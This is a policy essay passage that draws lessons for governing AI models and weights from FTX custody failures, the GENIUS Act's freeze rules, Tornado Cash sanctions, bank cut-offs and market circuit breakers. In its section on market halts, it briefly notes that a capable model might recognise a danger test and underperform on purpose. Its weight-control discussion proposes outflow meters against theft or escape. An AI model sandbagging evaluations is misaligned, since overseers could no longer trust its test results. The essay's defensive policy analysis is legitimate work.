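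A custodian with good backups removes that danger, but it may be dishonest or careless. The exchange FTX, which failed in November 2022, was both. Under its terms, customers kept title to their coins, but FTX let Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, spend customers' money. About $8 billion was missing when customers tried to withdraw their funds. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX's security was also poor, and thieves took more than $400 million of its digital currency around the day it filed for bankruptcy.

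FTX's bankruptcy plan values customers' holdings at November 2022 prices and pays most customers more than that amount. Someone who had left one bitcoin there got about $20,000 in early 2025, when a bitcoin cost over $90,000.

Segregation, the usual legal protection, requires a custodian to keep customers' assets apart from its own and not spend them. Local rules required two FTX subsidiaries to do this. LedgerX, in the United States, stayed solvent and open. FTX Japan let its customers withdraw their money from February 2023, about two years before the main exchange's customers began to receive theirs. The main exchange had promised segregation by contract, but that was not enough to protect its customers. Segregation therefore seems to work when a regulator enforces it.

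The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) applies the same idea to stablecoins, digital coins that issuers promise to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, such as one dollar. An issuer must hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and with narrow exceptions may not pledge or reuse these reserves. Any company that safeguards the reserves must treat them as its customers' property and protect them from its own creditors. If the issuer fails, coin holders have first claim on the reserves, and the bankruptcy court must try to order payments within 14 days of a hearing. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027.

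A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is much like the owner who keeps her own key. Losing the file matters less, because the firm can usually download it again. Extra copies are harmless unless the firm has trained the model on confidential data. The larger risk is that incompetent staff will fail to keep the model running or leave the server open to intruders. A more experienced outside host may do better, but a dishonest one could read the firm's requests or secretly answer them with a cheaper model.

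Suppose that a host's service is down for 10 hours a year, and that the firm's own staff would have 60 hours of downtime. An eighteen-day cut-off like the one in June 2026 would add 432 hours. Running the model in-house then reduces expected downtime only if the yearly chance of such a cut-off is above

(60 − 10) ÷ 432 ≈ 12%

These inputs are invented, and one long outage probably does more harm than the same amount of downtime spread over many short ones. Accounting for that would lower the figure. Still, a firm with weak technical staff could easily lose more to its own mistakes than to a host's betrayal.

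A bankrupt host can't leave customers short of weights the way FTX left customers short of coins, because every customer with a right to a model can have a complete copy. But a host could promise the same chips to too many customers, and some of them would get no capacity when they all needed it. Customers also need the law to treat their adapted models and stored conversations as their own property, so that a failed host's creditors can't sell them.

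### Freezing a stablecoin

A stablecoin exists as a list of balances inside a smart contract. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, the shared public record of a digital currency. The issuer freezes an address by using a special key to add it to the program's list of blocked addresses. When anyone orders a transfer, the program checks this list and blocks the transfer if the sender or the recipient is on it. The owner of a frozen coin can still sign orders with her key, but they have no effect.

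Under the GENIUS Act, a company may issue stablecoins only if it can technically carry out any "lawful order" to freeze, seize or destroy them, and complies with such orders. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the coins or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal as the law provides. This resembles ordering an AI company to suspend a named customer, whereas the June order was more like freezing every foreigner's dollars.

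A duty modelled on the GENIUS Act would require AI companies to build the means for narrow action before an emergency. Anthropic lacked those means in June. Under such a duty, officials could still choose broad action. The Act leaves the Treasury's older powers over dollar stablecoins intact, so its definition of a lawful order limits what issuers must be able to do but doesn't restrict the Treasury's use of those powers.

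The U.S. Congress was more careful about emergencies. In unusual circumstances, the Federal Reserve can restrict an issuer that a state has licensed, for example by limiting how many coins it may redeem. The Federal Reserve must give the state regulator 48 hours' notice. The issuer can then object in writing, and if the Federal Reserve doesn't answer within ten days, the restriction lapses. If the Federal Reserve upholds the restriction, the issuer can go straight to federal court. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an official's failure to answer would count as a refusal and the order would stay in force.

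Foreign issuers must also be able to obey American orders if they want exchanges to offer their coins in the United States. If an issuer disobeys an order, the Treasury can declare it noncompliant and give it 30 days to comply. If it still doesn't, the Treasury publishes a ban on trading the coin through American exchanges, which takes effect 30 days later. Exchanges that knowingly break the ban face fines of up to $100,000 a day per violation. The issuer can challenge the declaration in the D.C. Circuit.

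The same approach could work for a foreign company that sells access to a hosted model, because the company can close accounts. But if American law let cloud providers offer only models whose developers could shut down every copy, those providers would have to drop Kimi K3, however safe it was.

### Software that nobody can switch off

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hide where digital currency came from. A user puts a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with that password can later withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If a thousand people have made the same deposit, an observer can't easily tell whose money came out. One user wanted to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, while North Korean hackers used the pools to launder stolen money.

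The developers of Tornado Cash could at first change its pool contracts. In 2020, they gave up this ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove the pools. The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022. Circle, a stablecoin issuer, quickly froze about $75,000 of the coins it had issued that were held at the listed addresses, but neither Circle nor the Treasury could stop the pools.

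Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes some power to exclude others. He concluded that the pools aren't property because nobody can exclude anyone from them. A lower court had compared them to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. He added that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions, and that Congress could update the 1977 law.

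The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025 (Axios, *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list*, 2025). The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to the law firm Steptoe.

Published weights look similar at first, so a developer facing sanctions could argue from *Van Loon* that they aren't property either, but this argument has several problems.

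Developers usually publish weights under a licence, and some claim a right to exclude certain users, as Moonshot does with some large hosting businesses. The court accepted that patents and copyrights are property. If copyright covers weights, which is unsettled, the weights could legally be property even though nobody can control the copies in practice.

The pools also run on a network of independent computers that no single owner can switch off. A downloaded model, however, runs only on particular machines, which their owners can unplug, so each running copy is more like the vending machine than the pool. A government could therefore order a cloud company to stop running a published model without claiming that anyone controls the model everywhere.

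*Van Loon* interprets only one sanctions law and binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Export controls apply to software and technology whether or not anyone owns them, and the government could try to narrow their exception for published weights. The law firm BCLP thinks the court's reasoning would probably not apply where a group still has some control over its network or can exclude people from it. By that test, the reasoning would not cover Moonshot's own hosted service. The ruling would also not protect Moonshot as a company.

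The ruling does not protect individual developers either, because it left the government's ability to prosecute people largely intact, as Reed Smith points out. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and break sanctions. Prosecutors want to retry him on those charges, and the judge has set a date of 26 April 2027, though Storm has asked her to acquit him, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

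The GENIUS Act and *Van Loon* give developers opposite incentives. The Act requires stablecoin issuers to keep the ability to freeze coins, whereas under *Van Loon* the Tornado Cash software could not be sanctioned because its developers had permanently given up control of it. If AI law imposed duties only on companies that could stop their models, some might publish the weights to escape those duties. To prevent this, a legislature would have to regulate the decision to publish.

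### Cutting a bank off from the dollar

A bank in Zurich can't send dollars to Texas by itself, so it normally has an account, called a correspondent account, at a bank in the United States. When a client pays a Texan supplier $50,000, the Zurich bank instructs its American correspondent to take the money from that account and pass it to the supplier's bank. Banks send most such instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network based in Belgium. Because SWIFT doesn't move the money itself, a bank that loses access to it can still pay by slower and clumsier means, but a bank that loses its correspondent accounts has no dollars to send.

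Governments have used SWIFT both to cut off banks and to collect information. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT, with ten days' notice. The United States has used SWIFT mainly for information. After the *New York Times* revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was collecting European payment data from it, allied governments won limits on the programme and European oversight of each request, as Chavez recounts. Those limits are an encouraging precedent for countries that want rules on American access to AI data, but they didn't restrict the power to cut anyone off.

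The case of MBaer Merchant Bank shows how powerful the threat of a cut-off can be. MBaer was a small Zurich bank with almost 700 client relationships and CHF 4.9 billion in client assets. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, began enforcement proceedings against it in 2024 (FINMA, 2026). FINMA found that 98% of the assets MBaer had most recently taken in came from high-risk clients, and that the bank had repeatedly ignored its own compliance department and helped clients get around official asset freezes. In early February 2026, FINMA withdrew the bank's licence and ordered its liquidation. MBaer appealed, and a Swiss court barred FINMA from enforcing or announcing the liquidation while the appeal was pending.

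On 26 February, FinCEN, the US Treasury's unit against financial crime, proposed to cut MBaer off from the dollar. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would have prohibited American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for MBaer and required them to take steps to stop it from sending dollars through the accounts of other foreign banks. FINMA's decision was still not binding that day, according to FINMA's *Measures at MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026). MBaer withdrew its appeal the next day, and its liquidation began. The public had until 1 April to comment on the proposal, which the United States never finalised.

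Chavez and the Swiss law firm Goldblum both connect the withdrawal to American pressure. The timing supports them, but FINMA gives no reason for the withdrawal, and MBaer was already in serious trouble at home and might have lost the appeal anyway. Such appeals do sometimes succeed, however. In June 2026, the same Swiss court set aside most of FINMA's measures against another bank, according to *FINMA Measures Against Bank Set Aside* by Homburger, which represented that bank. The American proposal may therefore have ended a case that MBaer had some chance of winning.

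American law has safeguards for a measure like this. Before imposing it, the Treasury must consult other departments and the Federal Reserve, and consider whether the bank has legitimate business, whether other countries are acting, and how the measure would affect the payment system. The Treasury also gave its grounds at length in the proposal, unlike Lutnick in his letter to Anthropic, but many of them rest on non-public information, so outsiders can't check them. These safeguards didn't help MBaer because it gave up long before the comment period ended. A public threat can cause clients and business partners to leave at once, so a right to be heard before the final decision may come too late.

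MBaer said it had enough assets to pay all its clients in full, but according to Goldblum, they could afterwards receive payments only in Swiss francs, and at most CHF 100,000 each. The average client relationship was worth about CHF 7 million.

A similar measure against an AI company would forbid others to deal with it. Cloud companies might have to stop hosting its models, or chip makers to stop supplying it. Hegseth's attempted boycott of Anthropic worked this way, and sanctions against Moonshot could do the same. The effect would depend on what the company already had. A developer with its own weights, chips and electricity could keep its model running, though it might lose most of its customers. A bank, by contrast, needs other banks' cooperation for every dollar payment because it can't make dollars itself.

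### Halting a market by rule

Most freezes and cut-offs require an official to decide that someone has done wrong, but stock exchanges also have a shutdown that requires no such decision. American exchanges stop all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous close.

| Fall | Index level if it closed at 6,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
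| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two rules don't apply after 3:25pm. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The pauses give people time to check the news and find buyers. Everyone knows beforehand what will trigger them and when they will end.

The thresholds for trading halts need to be set carefully. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when the market moved 5% and a full closure when it moved 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, once within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the system. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before the next halt could trap them.

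A market halt needs no judgement because the index directly measures the event the rule is about. An AI halt would depend on inferring a hidden danger from indirect evidence. Tests of dangerous skills happen only occasionally, and their results depend on the tools and instructions testers give the model. A capable model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. A count of deaths or losses would be more reliable, but it would come too late. Counting alarms would be unreliable, since OpenAI's alert in July came weeks after the first warning signs.

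A false halt would also be much cheaper to set off in AI than in the stock market. Pushing the S&P 500 down by 7% would take an enormous amount of money, while a prankster or a rival could send an AI company thousands of suspicious requests for almost nothing. No current measure of a model's danger therefore seems reliable enough to justify shutting down a widely used model automatically.

Simple physical measurements could trigger narrower halts. The ten-year cap on outgoing data described earlier, about 25 kilobits a second, would let about 270 megabytes leave the machines in a day. A separate meter could disconnect them if more than 300 megabytes left in a day, which is 0.03% of a one-terabyte model. A false alarm would interrupt one research group for about an hour. An unexpected administrator account could also be frozen automatically until a second person approved it. These rules detect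 signs of theft or escape, not the model's capabilities, so they would miss a dangerous answer sent through an ordinary account.

### Which rules carry over to models

Separation of duties carries over well from finance to AI. FTX was the exchange, the custodian and a close partner of one of the largest traders, so no outsider had to approve a transfer of customers' money. In an AI company, the person who asks to copy the weights shouldn't also approve the copy and keep the record of it. Threshold schemes can enforce this by splitting a key into shares held by different people. A separate department isn't enough if managers can ignore it, as MBaer's managers could ignore their compliance staff. A safety team that can only advise the chief executive, as at OpenAI under its 2025 framework, is in a similarly weak position.

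Warning people before a freeze or cut-off is useful in some cases and harmful in others. The GENIUS Act requires the Treasury to coordinate with stablecoin issuers, where it can, before blocking a foreigner's coins. It doesn't require the Treasury to warn the issuers, since the owner could move the coins within seconds. Someone suspected of copying a model's weights shouldn't be warned either, but a hospital that depends on the model should be, because the warning lets it switch to a fallback and doesn't help a thief.

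Appeals work best when the disputed order does little permanent damage before the appeal is decided. The Swiss court protected MBaer from such damage by pausing the order, but pausing every AI shutdown order during an appeal would be reckless, because some of those models could be attacking hospitals. The lapse rule in the GENIUS Act is a better pattern for AI.

Finance's continuity plans are harder to apply to AI companies. A failed bank's customers mostly need their money, which another bank can pay out. Customers of a failed AI company need the service itself, so somebody must keep paying for chips, electricity and staff. A government that orders a cut-off can at least allow time to adjust. The United States let American users of Kaspersky's security software receive updates for a while after banning it, and licensed Huawei to keep existing networks running, as Chavez notes. But officials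 could have refused both, and existing rules let them revoke some licences "in whole or in part, without notice".

Financial rules that depend on counting or tracing an asset work because only one person can spend a given dollar and a ledger records who that is. They work poorly for model weights, because many people can use copies of the same weights at once and no ledger records who has them.

| Problem | A stablecoin | Model weights |
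|---|---|---|
| Noticing a theft | The owner's balance falls | The owner still has the file |
| Following the stolen asset | The public ledger shows each transfer | No record of copies exists unless the copiers keep one |
| Freezing it | The issuer blocks the address | The owner of each machine must act |
| Making the victim whole | Somebody pays the same amount | Money can't restore exclusive possession |
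| Auditing the holder | Accountants compare coins with reserves | An auditor can check the known copies but can't rule out others |

The GENIUS Act requires each stablecoin issuer to have an accounting firm examine its reserve report every month, and makes it a crime for an executive to knowingly certify a false report. A similar report on model weights could list every authorised copy and who had access to it, with the same penalties for false statements. This would at least help investigators after a theft.

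Chips are more like money than model weights are. Two customers can't use the same chip at full capacity at once, and an inspector can count the machines in a building. Rules borrowed from banking should therefore work better for computing capacity and customer accounts than for weights.
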